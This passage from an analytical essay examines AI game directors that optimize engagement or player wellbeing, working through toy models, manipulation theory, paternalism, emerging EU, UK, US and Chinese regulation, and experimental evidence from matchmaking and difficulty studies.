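The reflective self can foresee all this, so she never opens the game if S would be negative, and both quantities are then zero. The company can observe T but not S.

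Suppose, using invented numbers, that W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8, and that the game has no hooks at first.

| Version of the game | p | Matches she wants | Extra matches | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More varied maps (q = 0.83) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Next match starts by itself | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Stronger hooks | 0.67 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
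| Even stronger hooks | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 0 (8 if she played) | 0 (−0.5 if she played) |

Better maps and an automatic start both lengthen the session from five matches to six. The maps make the player better off and the automatic start makes her worse off, but the studio can't tell from session length which has happened. If the studio keeps strengthening the hooks, the average session grows to 7.5 matches, at which point her welfare is exactly zero. If the hooks get any stronger, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no benefit.

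A studio needn't remove every hook, because the things that make a match hard to stop playing often make it better too. Suppose that v rises by 0.8p as the hooks get stronger. Her welfare then peaks at 3.5, with p = 0.5 and sessions of six matches, compared with 2.5 with no hooks. Engagement peaks at about 10.9 matches, where her welfare is again zero.

Maximizing engagement can also leave players worse off without any hooks, if a studio pads the content. Suppose a ten-hour story is worth 3 units an hour to a player whose time is worth 1 unit an hour. Its net benefit is 20. If the studio pads it to thirty hours worth 1.5 units each, the net benefit falls to 15. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for the user only through extra moreishness or this kind of padding. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value,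 maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare.

A game with one puzzle a day probably fits that favorable case, as does a story told in chapters of similar quality, because the player decides each time whether to go on. Match-three games and shooters that put players straight into the next match are more likely to have a moreishness problem. Long role-playing games that make people repeat chores between the good parts risk the stretching problem. But the design matters more than the genre, and a harmless puzzle game can become moreish if the next puzzle starts automatically.

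The model leaves out some things that matter for games. It treats every match as an independent draw, so it doesn't account for practice, story or friendship. It also leaves out how past play can change a person's appetite for more, which Kleinberg and colleagues note is part of addiction. And it assumes that the player correctly predicts how much she will overplay. A real player who underestimated this might open the version with the strongest hooks every night and be worse off each time.

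One practical suggestion from the model is to insert breaks. A player who still wants another match loses a few seconds, while one who has kept playing without really wanting to gets a chance to leave. If many people quit right after a break, the studio has evidence that the game keeps people playing longer than they want. The studio can also check whether fewer people open the game as sessions get longer. People who expect a bad evening may stay away, which partly supports the defenders of engagement who want to measure it over longer periods. Surveys could also help, though they have their own measurement problems.

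### Steering a contented player

The players in this model regret some of their evening. Other critics object to directors even when players have no regrets. Sax and Ausloos (2021), in *Getting under your skin(s)*, examine *Fortnite*, Epic Games' free-to-play shooter, using a definition of manipulation with four conditions:

- The influence makes its target serve the manipulator's ends.
- The manipulator intends this.
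- It works through the target's cognitive or emotional weaknesses.
- At least part of it is hidden, whether that is its presence, its purpose or how it works.

All four have to hold at once. Sax and Ausloos think manipulation is wrong because it makes people act for reasons they can't fully understand or control.

The first two conditions describe almost any business, so Sax and Ausloos concentrate on the others. As of January 2020, *Fortnite* ran in ten-week seasons and gave out some items only through temporary challenges, which played on the fear of missing out. It showed players the better rewards they would have earned with a paid pass. An Epic researcher had explained in a public lecture how to layer predictable and random rewards so that players always have a reason to continue. Sax and Ausloos also cite a patent, filed by Activision rather than Epic, for matching players with more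 skilled ones whose equipment they might then want to buy. They admit they can't prove what Epic intended, and claim only that the game has "manipulative potential."

The definition separates some directors that look alike to players. EA deliberately hid its choice of boards in the match-three game and used it to get people to play more. It is less clear whether EA exploited a weakness, because giving an easy board to someone about to quit could be bait or simply help. Hamlet's health packs were also hidden, but they were meant to serve the player's own fun, so they probably don't count as manipulation.

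A player can be manipulated and still be content. The questionnaire that Ryan and colleagues used measures whether people *feel* free, and a director that steers players well won't disturb that feeling. Suppose a director has learned that a player always tries again after a narrow loss, so it arranges narrow losses. She may report high autonomy and a good mood. Sax and Ausloos would say that she still lacks something important, because she doesn't know why she keeps playing. If they are right, a director can't protect autonomy just by maximizing need satisfaction scores.

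A director said to optimize wellbeing could still manipulate players. In *Optimization of what?*, Sax (2021) argues that commercial health apps promise to improve their users' health while mainly optimizing engagement. The evidence is indirect. For the meditation app Headspace, Sax had to rely on job advertisements, including one for an analyst to find ways to raise growth, retention and revenue. But Sax also makes a more general point that holds for games, which is that the data and access that let software help people also let it manipulate them. A director that can detect when a player is lonely could introduce her to a friendly team or sell her an in-game companion.

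*Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), a policy brief for the European Union, argues that the harm is structural. Providers want users' time, attention and money, while users have an interest in developing and exercising their autonomy. Rules that examine one decision at a time miss how the whole design favors the provider. The argument fits game directors well, since the overall design can favor the provider even if no single match or health pack is deceptive.

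Sas, Krack and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback to the European Commission's Call for Evidence*, share the concern about the imbalance between companies and players but are more cautious about blaming design for compulsive play. They cite research in which gaming disorder often results from people coping with existing mental health problems, and they want regulators to rely on evidence about specific features. They also note that a design's effects depend on the person. That makes general rules harder to write, but a director with information about the individual player may have an advantage over a fixed design.

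### Who decides what is good for the player?

The obvious objection is that a studio is being paternalistic when it decides an adult has played enough, because it replaces her judgment with its own. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make a similar choice by treating the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. In their formula, a match played on impulse is a pure loss, even if she enjoyed it. If that match were worth f to her, the loss would be W − f, and with f = 1 the extra match in the table would cause no loss. The reflective self can also be wrong. Her plan to play for only half an hour may come from a parent's contempt for games, and her best evening of the month may be one when she played longer than planned.

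If critics call a wellbeing director paternalistic, its defenders can reply that an engagement director steers players too. This reply works against engagement directors, but not against an ordinary game with a difficulty menu, which doesn't steer individual players. Someone who objects to paternalism could consistently reject both kinds of director.

A better reply is to set the standard by what the player herself would want from games when she is calm and understands what the director does. She might want two hours on weeknights and no limit on Saturdays, or she might want no help at all. An alarm clock wakes a sleeper who would rather stay in bed, but it isn't paternalistic, because she set it. The director should be as easy to overrule as the alarm. It can remind the player of the time and offer a short mission, but it shouldn't lock her out if she changes her mind and wants to keep playing.

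This standard also helps with games that are supposed to be unpleasant. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) describes a game that adds dangers as the player's stress rises, which may be exactly what a horror fan wants. In a very hard game, dying forty times is part of what makes the forty-first attempt satisfying. A director that minimized distress would ruin both games. In the experiments by Ryan and colleagues, *Zelda* left students with less energy but higher self-esteem, so a director that protected their energy would have steered them away from a game they liked. It makes more sense to ask whether the player is glad the next day that she played, though the director still has to detect when she has stopped enjoying the fear.

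Designers must also decide whose account of a good life the director should use. According to self-determination theory, everyone needs connection, but a nurse who has spent all day with patients may play a farming game at night to be alone. A director that tried to raise her connection score might fill her farm with strangers. The score itself may also be flawed. *I Would Not Be This Version of Myself Today* reports a criticism that a standard questionnaire assumes multiplayer features satisfy the need for relatedness, when players may also find it in fictional characters. If the standard is the player's considered judgment, the director can use the theory to suggest what might help the nurse, and she can reject the suggestion.

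Many adults have never thought about how games should fit into their lives, and young children may be unable to. The paternalism objection is much weaker for children, because parents already make such decisions for them. *AI Native Games* also warns that children may treat conversational characters as social beings, which makes them easier to pressure. For adults who have expressed no view, the studio has to choose a default, and it should prefer one that does little harm if it has guessed wrong. Ending missions at a natural stopping point is one such default, since a player who wants to continue only has to press a button.

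## The case for legal limits and player control

The cases for engagement and for wellbeing both assume that a director should maximize a single quantity and that the studio should choose it. Many people reject at least one of these assumptions. Regulators and consumer groups mostly want to let companies pursue engagement or fun within fixed limits on spending, time and the treatment of children. Some designers would rather let players set the goal, and others think the game's designer should set it.

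Legal limits and player control both avoid much of the difficulty of measuring wellbeing. A regulator can use sales records and a child's age to check whether a game sold random rewards to a twelve-year-old, without having to define wellbeing.

### How a limit works

Suppose a studio asks players how long they want to play in an evening, then tries three policies for its director and counts how many players go over their own limit under each. The numbers here are invented.

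| Policy | Average play per evening | Players who exceed their own limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 60 minutes | 4% |
| B | 55 minutes | 2% |
| C | 45 minutes | 1% |

A director that maximizes playtime picks A. If the studio adds a rule that no more than 2% of players may exceed their limit, the rule excludes A, and the director picks B because it gives more play than C. Formally, the director looks for the policy π that solves

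maximize E(π) subject to H(π) ≤ 2

where E(π) is the average minutes of play and H(π) is the percentage of players who exceed their limit.

The studio could instead keep a single score and subtract λ minutes for every percentage point of players who exceed their limit. The scores are then 60 − 4λ for A, 55 − 2λ for B and 45 − λ for C. B beats A if λ is more than 2.5 and beats C if λ is less than 10, so the director picks B only if the studio treats each percentage point as worth between 2.5 and 10 minutes of average play. With a smaller penalty it picks A, and with a larger one it picks C.

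So far the cap and the penalty can select the same policy, but they can diverge when the director finds new ones. Suppose it discovers policy D, which produces 90 minutes of play and makes 8% of players exceed their limit. With a penalty of 5 minutes per percentage point, D scores 50 and B scores 45, so the director switches to D and four times as many people overrun. The cap still selects B. Under a penalty, a sufficiently engaging policy can score highest even if it causes more overruns. This is a good reason to prefer caps for harms that we don't want anyone to accept in exchange for more play, especially if we expect directors to get better at finding new policies.

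Caps have their own problems. A 2% cap doesn't reward a director for lowering the figure to 1%, and it rules out a policy that produces 2.1% even if players would love it. The cap also counts someone who plays five minutes too long the same as someone who plays until dawn.

An average can also hide a badly affected group. If a tenth of players are under 18, and 11% of those minors exceed their limit compared with 1% of adults, the overall figure is exactly 2%. To notice this, the studio would need a separate cap for minors.

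The director also must not be able to influence the limits. If it controls the screen where players choose them, it can comply by suggesting a four-hour limit to everyone.

Most legal limits are cruder than this. A ban on selling loot boxes to children removes an action from the director's list regardless of its effects. That makes the ban easier to enforce, but the director might find another action with much the same effect. A cap on outcomes would also cover tricks that nobody thought to ban, if the studio or a regulator could measure the outcome honestly.

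### Letting players or designers set the goal

The designer Jenova Chen (unconnected with the matchmaking papers) made the best-known argument for player control with a game, the 2006 student project *flOw*. The player is a small creature that swims through layers of a dark sea and eats other creatures. Eating one kind takes the player down to a harder layer, and eating another takes them back up. Players therefore adjust the difficulty constantly as part of play, without opening a menu.

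Chen objected that automatic systems measure only players' performance. A player may enjoy driving cars off cliffs even as the software records repeated failures. Players know without any sensors whether they are having fun. But frequent questions about difficulty would break the concentration they were meant to protect, so Chen built the choice of difficulty into the gameplay.

Assist modes are a more common form of player control. *Celeste*, a difficult platform game from 2018, has a menu that lets players slow the game down, give their character unlimited stamina or make her invincible. Players, rather than the game, decide whether they need help, and they know exactly what they have changed. This avoids the hidden influence that Sax and Ausloos object to.

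The same idea could extend beyond difficulty. A player could tell the director that tonight she wants to finish a chapter, practice until she improves, or relax for half an hour and stop. The director would still need a proxy for "relax" and could choose a bad one, but it would be optimizing for a goal she had chosen.

People don't always choose well, though. A newcomer can't know which difficulty she'll enjoy in a game she has never played, and a proud one may pick "hard" and give up. In multiplayer games, one person's choice also affects everyone else. In the earlier four-player matchmaking example, suppose the weak player W1 opts out of engagement-optimized matchmaking and asks for an even match. W1 must then play W2, which leaves S1 to play S2, a match the software would have avoided, so W1's choice has in effect changed the matchmaking objective for all four players.

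Other designers want to set the goal themselves. Hidetaka Miyazaki, who directed the difficult action game *Sekiro* (2019), defended its lack of difficulty settings by saying that everyone should face the same challenge and be able to discuss it on the same terms. A fixed game also can't learn an individual's weaknesses. But designers can misjudge difficulty, as EA's did. They also work for studios, and a designer who needs to raise retention can add a login streak without an AI director.

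I expect player control to work best for adults who play alone and know roughly what they want. It helps much less for children and for people who set limits but can't keep to them. Of these groups, legislators have focused on children.

### Rules for AI systems

The EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

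The European Commission published guidelines on these bans in the same month. One of their examples is a game that uses AI to study how individual children behave, then creates personalized and unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The AI in this example is a game director optimizing for engagement. The guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the Commission interprets the law.

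Most directors probably fall outside the bans, because the harm has to be significant. A regulator would struggle to show that the extra playtime from EA's match-three system seriously harmed anybody, even if players got nothing out of it.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, then at least every three hours they must remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot isn't human.

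The law exempts a video game bot only if it is limited to replies about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation on unrelated topics. The exemption covers a blacksmith who will talk only about swords, but not a traveling companion who asks about the player's divorce. If the companion also remembers the answer and builds a relationship on it, the studio may well be operating a companion chatbot.

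China's internet regulator came closer to regulating the objective itself. Its draft rules of December 2025 covered AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. (China separately limits how long minors may play online games.) It also barred providers from making addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a design goal. That ban would be hard to enforce because few companies write "addiction" in a design document. If the document says "retention" instead, a regulator has to show that designing for retention in that product amounts to designing for addiction.

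### The Digital Fairness Act

The most detailed rules for games are in the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. The regulation would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty duties for digital businesses. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission cites risks to consumers' "mental and physical wellbeing" as well as to their economic interests. The European Parliament and the member states can still change the text, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the final version enters into force.

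Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, describes how the published proposal separates adults from minors:

| Feature | Adults | Players under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid loot boxes and other paid random rewards | Legal, with odds shown and a simple way to switch them off | Prohibited |
| Paying to win or to progress | Legal | Prohibited |
| Paid virtual currency | Legal, with real-money values shown | Off unless a parent approves |

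The rules for minors would apply when a game is directed at them, or when the company knows with reasonable certainty that a player is under 18.

Two other parts of the proposal matter more for directors. Article 10 would prohibit companies from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the similar rule in the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, while this one would cover any business with an online interface. The Digital Services Act's definition of an interface includes whole apps, so a game would count if courts read the new law the same way.

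"Economic behavior" can include the behavior of a player who never pays. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal explicitly treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision." A director that manipulated someone into playing for another hour could therefore break the law without selling anything. It's much less clear when changing the difficulty amounts to manipulation, and a court would have to decide whether that depends on the purpose of a hidden change.

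Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Adults would get the right to switch these features off, and the Commission could add more later. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions among these features. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report on the draft, describes the last group as AI that simulates a human relationship to keep people interacting. A game companion that acts hurt when the player logs off would likely belong in this group.

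According to The Next Web, the article covers features designed to encourage compulsive use and features that a company could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. The second group matters for software that learns. An AI director could learn by trial and error that narrow losses after midnight keep people up playing, even if nobody at the studio intended that. If the studio's own test results showed the pattern, it would find it hard to plead ignorance.

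The proposal also bans personalized prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the company knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Under the new definition, a person's circumstances can make them vulnerable only if they are grave enough to impair their judgment. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that ordinary exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. An AI director could plausibly detect that a player is lonely from how she plays, but ordinary loneliness probably wouldn't meet the legal test.

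In the largest cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The KIDS Act, a companion proposal from September 2026, covers children's safety online, including the age checks that the Digital Fairness Act leaves to it. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which create legal duties.

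The proposal had considerable political support before it appeared. The Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report* records that Parliament voted 483 to 92 in November 2025 for a non-binding resolution calling for stronger protection of minors through the act. In June 2026, Spain asked for limits on loot boxes and pay-to-win, according to Agence Europe's *Spain wants “clear safeguards” for minors in future Digital Fairness Act*.

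### What the industry objects to

Two European trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate." In a joint statement quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), they predicted fewer games and less choice for European players, and argued that the act would undermine protections that already work, such as age ratings, parental controls and spending tools.

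Ilkka Paananen, who runs the mobile studio Supercell, gave a more concrete version of the economic argument in remarks reported by Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026). He wrote that about 95% of Supercell's monthly players pay nothing, and that if the law makes it harder for the rest to pay, there will be fewer free games for everyone. The mechanism is real, and people who like free games should take it seriously. But we can't use the 95% figure to estimate how many games would disappear, because it doesn't show how much of the revenue comes from minors or from the kinds of purchase that the act would restrict.

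Paananen also objected to showing prices in euros, because players buy currency in bundles at different rates and "any euro figure is a guess." The proposal bases the figure on the full amount the player paid and ignores bonuses. If someone pays €20 for 2,000 coins and gets 500 more free, a 1,000-coin item would be shown as €10, although it really cost them €8. Paananen is right that the figure can be inaccurate, but it is still far more informative than "1,000 coins," and the error overstates the price, which is safer for someone deciding whether to buy than understating it.

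A more serious problem is deciding which games count as directed at children. A company could use age ratings as evidence, and the trade bodies think this would include every game rated below 18 by PEGI, Europe's industry-run rating system. Since June 2026, PEGI has rated games with paid random items at 16 or higher. Petrov points out that, on the industry's reading, a 16 rating meant to warn parents about loot boxes would also put the game in the group that can't sell them. Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (2026) reports that under another test in the leaked draft, minors would be a significant part of a game's audience if they made up at least 25% of it.

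Germany's industry association, game, objects that the same bans would apply to six-year-olds and 17-year-olds. I think that's a fair criticism, because a 17-year-old can reasonably expect more say over her own spending. A law could phase the limits out with age.

Todd Green, president of the *Candy Crush* company King, worries that studios won't be able to tell whether ordinary progression mechanics fall within the rules. AI directors would make this harder. The ban on pay-to-progress covers paid ways past artificial difficulty walls, but when software sets the difficulty for each player, it isn't obvious which walls are artificial. Suppose a match-three game like EA's gives a teenager the hardest board three times and then offers to sell her extra moves. The studio can say that the board is part of the game and some people beat it. A regulator could reply that the studio had an easier board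 and chose not to use it. The director's records would at least show which boards it had evaluated.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, attacks the concept of addictive design. Its European technology head, Patrick Grady, contends that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, that social media addiction isn't a recognized disorder, and that addictive design might as well include books and television. The second point is weaker for games, since the World Health Organization recognizes gaming disorder. But that recognition isn't evidence that streaks or autoplay cause the disorder, so Grady's objection about the lack of evidence for particular features still stands.

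Grady is also right that "excessive" needs a standard. The player's own limit could be that standard, as in the example of policies A, B and C. A novel that keeps a reader up until three in the morning would sometimes fail the same test, but a novelist can't watch the reader, learn which chapter endings keep her reading and rewrite the next one before she gets there.

According to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued during the consultation that existing EU law already covers these harms. Domínguez de Olazábal partly agrees, saying that existing law often prohibits deceptive design but hasn't stopped it from spreading, because regulators have to prove unfairness through a complicated assessment each time. A short list of banned practices is much easier to enforce.

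The cost is also disputed. The Commission's impact assessment puts the benefit to consumers at €13.7 billion a year, and 张 reports an estimated ongoing cost to businesses of €678 million a year. Neither figure is specific to games. The benefit includes the value of lost time, so it depends on a judgment about how much time people wasted online. Anyone who accepts the argument from choice will think that part of the figure is much too high.

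### Who has to use the off switch?

Critics on the other side think the proposal asks too much of users. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, complains that Article 17 mostly just requires an off switch, and leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies deliberately designed and tested. The Commission considered making companies turn attention-maximizing features off by default for everyone. It rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the experience of consumers. Yet among those respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in. (People who answer consultations and already want action aren't typical players, so this doesn't tell us what most players would choose.)

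Domínguez de Olazábal expects companies to repeat what they did with cookie banners, when they made the right to refuse tracking hard to use and then blamed the law for the annoyance. The proposal would partly guard against this by banning deliberately complicated refusals and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. Sibony and colleagues note a further ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance. A studio that put the switch six menus deep, or asked the player every evening whether she wanted her streaks back, would be taking a considerable legal risk.

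Those rules help only players who look for the off switch. With AI directors, that could be almost nobody, because players don't see the adjustments as they see notifications and streaks. A right to turn the adjustments off does little unless studios must first tell players that they exist.

Turning everything off by default would have drawbacks too. A beginner who keeps dying may need the hidden help most, and she is also the least likely to find the setting that provides it. So the right default probably depends on the feature. Streaks could start off, since a player who likes them will notice they're missing and can turn them on. Help for struggling players could start on, as long as the game shows that it's on. Setting defaults this way is more complicated than using one rule for all engaging features, but it should do less harm.

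Off switches also create a legal risk, because a company might argue that a feature can't be manipulative if anyone can disable it. Domínguez de Olazábal wants legislators to make clear that a feature with an off switch could still break the general ban on manipulation.

Consumer and children's groups had wanted a stronger proposal. The European consumer organization BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for a ban on premium virtual currencies, paid loot boxes and pay-to-win for players of every age, though BEUC welcomed the weaker proposal when it arrived. Child Helpline International's *A childhood free of exploitation* (2026) asks for rules on specific features, including threats of lost progress and AI-driven emotional reinforcement, but says regulators should judge each feature by the service it belongs to and its effect on the child. That would be fairer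 to harmless games than applying one list of rules to every game, but it would bring back some of the case-by-case work that makes the current law slow.

### Britain's voluntary plan

The UK government has so far relied on the industry to act. In 2022 it concluded that loot boxes don't meet the legal definition of gambling, and in July 2023 the industry published its own guidance on protecting players. The government then commissioned independent research on whether the guidance was working, and published the results on 4 December 2026.

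*Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children, in which 45% of the children had spent money on loot boxes. Most parents knew about parental controls, but a third lacked even a basic understanding of what loot boxes are. The government concluded that the current measures had not been fully effective. The survey doesn't show how much harm the purchases do, but its findings weaken the case for a system that depends on parents to make informed decisions.

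The government responded with a four-point plan:

- better tools for checking players' ages
- more awareness of the risks
- clearer information
- monitoring and reporting by the industry

Ukie, the British trade body, agreed to get the industry to carry it out. This is a promise, so a company that ignores it breaks no new law.

Britain and the EU also disagree about whether parents should be able to allow loot boxes. The British government wants no child to have access to them without informed parental permission. The EU proposal would ban their sale to minors even if a parent approved, although it would let parents turn on virtual currencies. Ukie prefers the British approach and objects that blanket restrictions stop parents from deciding what is right for their own child. That argument would be stronger if more parents understood loot boxes.

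The British plan is also much narrower. It concerns loot boxes, while the EU proposal covers streaks, manipulative interfaces and some AI companions. A studio could follow every part of the British plan and still set its AI director to maximize playtime.

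## Whether the difficulty and matches that keep people playing are the ones they enjoy

If the difficulty and opponents that keep people playing were also the ones they enjoy most, a director set to maximize playtime would do little harm, and both sides of the dispute could use the same software. Game companies have run large experiments on what keeps people playing, and academics have run small ones on what people enjoy, but hardly anyone has measured both in the same players for longer than a session or two.

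The experiments suggest that enjoyment and retention go together when a match or level is plainly bad. They are much weaker evidence about a director that searches for whatever setting keeps the most players.

### Looser matchmaking in Call of Duty

Activision's *The Role of Skill in Matchmaking* (2024) describes a test in *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III*. For a month in early 2024, the matchmaker gave skill less weight for half the players in North America. It allowed a wider gap between the best and worst players in a match, and it admitted groups whose average skill was further from everyone else's. The other half kept the usual settings. Activision did not tell players about the test, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players, Activision study suggests* (2024).

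Activision sorted players into ten equal groups by skill. Significantly fewer people came back within 14 days in every group except the most skilled, where more came back. Quitting mid-match rose for 80% of players and fell meaningfully only for the top tenth. Blowouts (wins by more than 30 points in the team deathmatch mode) became more common for everyone.

The paper gives the size of these effects only in charts and concedes that the drop in returning players "may appear small," but it argues that the losses would compound. If looser matching cut the number of players who return each fortnight by 1%, about 6% fewer would be left after six fortnights. The effect could shrink over time if the most easily annoyed players leave first. Activision predicts it would grow, because each time the weakest players leave, the next weakest take their place at the bottom and start losing more. A one-month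 test can't show which would happen.

Most players probably enjoyed the usual matchmaking more than the looser matches, though Activision says it has no direct measure of fun, and it reports no survey results from this test. It relies on earlier surveys, in which players reported less fun when quitting and blowouts were more common. Less quitting doesn't always mean more fun, since a studio could reduce quitting by locking quitters out for an hour, and nobody would enjoy the game more. But in this test the looser matches were also more lopsided, and most people dislike losing badly.

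The top tenth probably didn't. Activision also tried the opposite change, matching players more tightly by skill. Quitting fell for 90% of players and the weakest got more kills, but the results were worse for highly skilled players, and the company didn't adopt the change. Strong players do better against weak opponents, who do worse as a result, so no matchmaker can give everyone the match they would most enjoy. A comparison of two *Call of Duty* games shows how much is at stake for the weakest tenth. They finished in the bottom half of a match close to 90% of the time in a game that gave little weight to skill, and about 75% of the time in one that gave it more. (The two games differed in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker than the experiment.)

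These results don't refute engagement-optimized matchmaking, which deliberately creates uneven matches, because Activision only compared its usual system with a looser version of it. It didn't test software that chooses particular mismatches for their effect on particular players. In the models fitted to Lichess data, random pairing was also generally worse than skill-based matchmaking, but optimized pairing was better. Xiao Lei, who helped develop those models, said in the INFORMS release that "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing."

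### Weaker opponents and losing streaks

*Match experiences affect interest*, a study of server logs, is consistent with Lei's remark. It covers about six million matches played by 262,000 people over 42 days in *Everybody's Marble*, an online board game. The researchers used two-way fixed effects, a method that in effect compares each player with herself at other times and removes changes that affected everyone at once. Players were more likely to stop after facing much stronger opponents. They were more likely to keep playing after facing weaker opponents than after facing evenly matched ones.

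These opponents were not randomly assigned. Someone who plays at three in the morning may get a badly matched opponent because few people are online, and may also be about to stop for the night. The method controls for stable differences between players but not for coincidences like this. A game also can't apply the finding to everyone, because giving one player a weaker opponent gives that opponent a stronger one.

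Consecutive wins could increase churn, while the effect of consecutive losses depended on the player's level. A director optimizing for engagement would therefore have a reason to end some winning streaks. Whether it should do so depends on why the winners leave, but the log records them all as churn regardless of the reason. A harder sixth match might help a player who was bored after five easy victories, but it might spoil the evening of one who had enjoyed herself and decided to stop while she was ahead.

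Bots can give someone an easy win without making another person lose. *Interlopers or Catalysts?*, a study of computer-controlled players in the battle royale shooter *PUBG*, includes comments from players who found easier matches relaxing after a run of losses and said these matches restored their confidence. For them, the matches that kept them playing may well have been the ones they wanted. But these comments can't show how common the feeling was, or whether players would still feel that way if they learned they had beaten bots.

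### Easier puzzles for players who are drifting away

*Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on difficulty. A mobile game company tested easier boards in a match-three game on about 330,000 people who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. For about 42% of them, chosen at random, the software checked every midnight how much each person had played over the past seven days. The less they had played, the easier it made their boards, by putting pieces of the same color next to each other more often. Everyone else got the usual boards.

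The easier boards made a large difference on the first day:

| First-day result | Usual boards | Easier boards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per person | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |

Over the next 30 days, people in the easier group played on one more day and completed ten more rounds on average, which Ascarza and colleagues describe as roughly a 20% increase in engagement. EA's match-three test, which wasn't limited to people who had nearly stopped playing, raised play by 4% to 9%.

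The company had expected easier boards to reduce spending, because players buy extras to get past hard levels. In any given round, players with easier boards were indeed less likely to use an extra. But they played more rounds and were more willing to pay at the game's "gates." At these gates, which came every 20 levels starting at level 40, players had to wait five days or pay about a dollar to continue. People who had just made good progress were more eager to keep going. Using typical industry figures for advertising, Ascarza and colleagues estimate that the easier boards brought in an extra 7 or 8 cents per player over 30 days.

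The policy helped players who were struggling to make progress and made the company money, which supports the hope that treating players well is profitable. But part of the money came from players paying to remove a five-day wait that the company had built into the game. Ascarza and colleagues didn't ask players whether they enjoyed the game more, so we can't tell how much of the extra play came from pleasure in winning and how much from a stronger urge to reach the next level.

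Players who had been stuck on a level for many rounds responded with more extra play than average but produced the smallest gain in revenue. Past spenders responded with no more extra play than average but produced more than twice the average gain in revenue. If a studio could help only some of its players, a director maximizing revenue would choose the spenders, while one trying to relieve frustration would choose the players who were stuck. The studio in this experiment didn't have to choose, because it could help everyone.

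Ascarza and colleagues studied only low-activity players, and they warn that making the game too easy could put off people who want a challenge. They also leave open whether players who get help learn less, and so struggle more when the help stops.

EA's system could make boards easier, but it could also make them harder when a failure would lengthen the game. Both companies increased play, though their policies could feel very different to players. So we can't tell from a rise in rounds played whether the director has been helping players or holding them back.

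### Asking players whether they enjoyed it

In laboratory studies, researchers do ask players what they enjoy, but most of these studies are small. In *Colwell's Castle Defence*, Colwell and Glavin (2018) built a game in which players defend a castle from waves of enemies. In the fixed version, each wave had three more enemies than the last. In the adaptive version, the software added between one and five, depending on how much health the player and the castle gate had left. Thirty people played each version three times without being told which was which, and they favored the adaptive one in questionnaires.

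However, everyone played the adaptive version second, so practice could explain some of the difference. Colwell and Glavin also based their comparisons on the eight weakest and eight strongest players, leaving out those in the middle, for whom the adjustment changed little. An experiment that randomized the order and analyzed everyone might have found a smaller effect.

The adaptive version sent strong players more enemies early on, so they lost sooner. Colwell and Glavin regarded this as an improvement, because these players had complained that the early levels were boring. A director that maximized the length of each game would not have made this change. One that maximized total playtime might have made it, if a short, exciting game led people to start another.

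More recent work hasn't settled the matter. Dahlberg (2025), in *AI-driven Player Experience Modeling in Serious Games for Software Engineering*, compared the original version of *Elara*, a game that teaches programming, with one that adapted to the player, and reported benefits for learning and motivation. The adaptive version both changed the difficulty and gave personalized guidance, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Well-timed hints might account for most of the benefit. People who play to learn programming may also want different things from people who play to relax.

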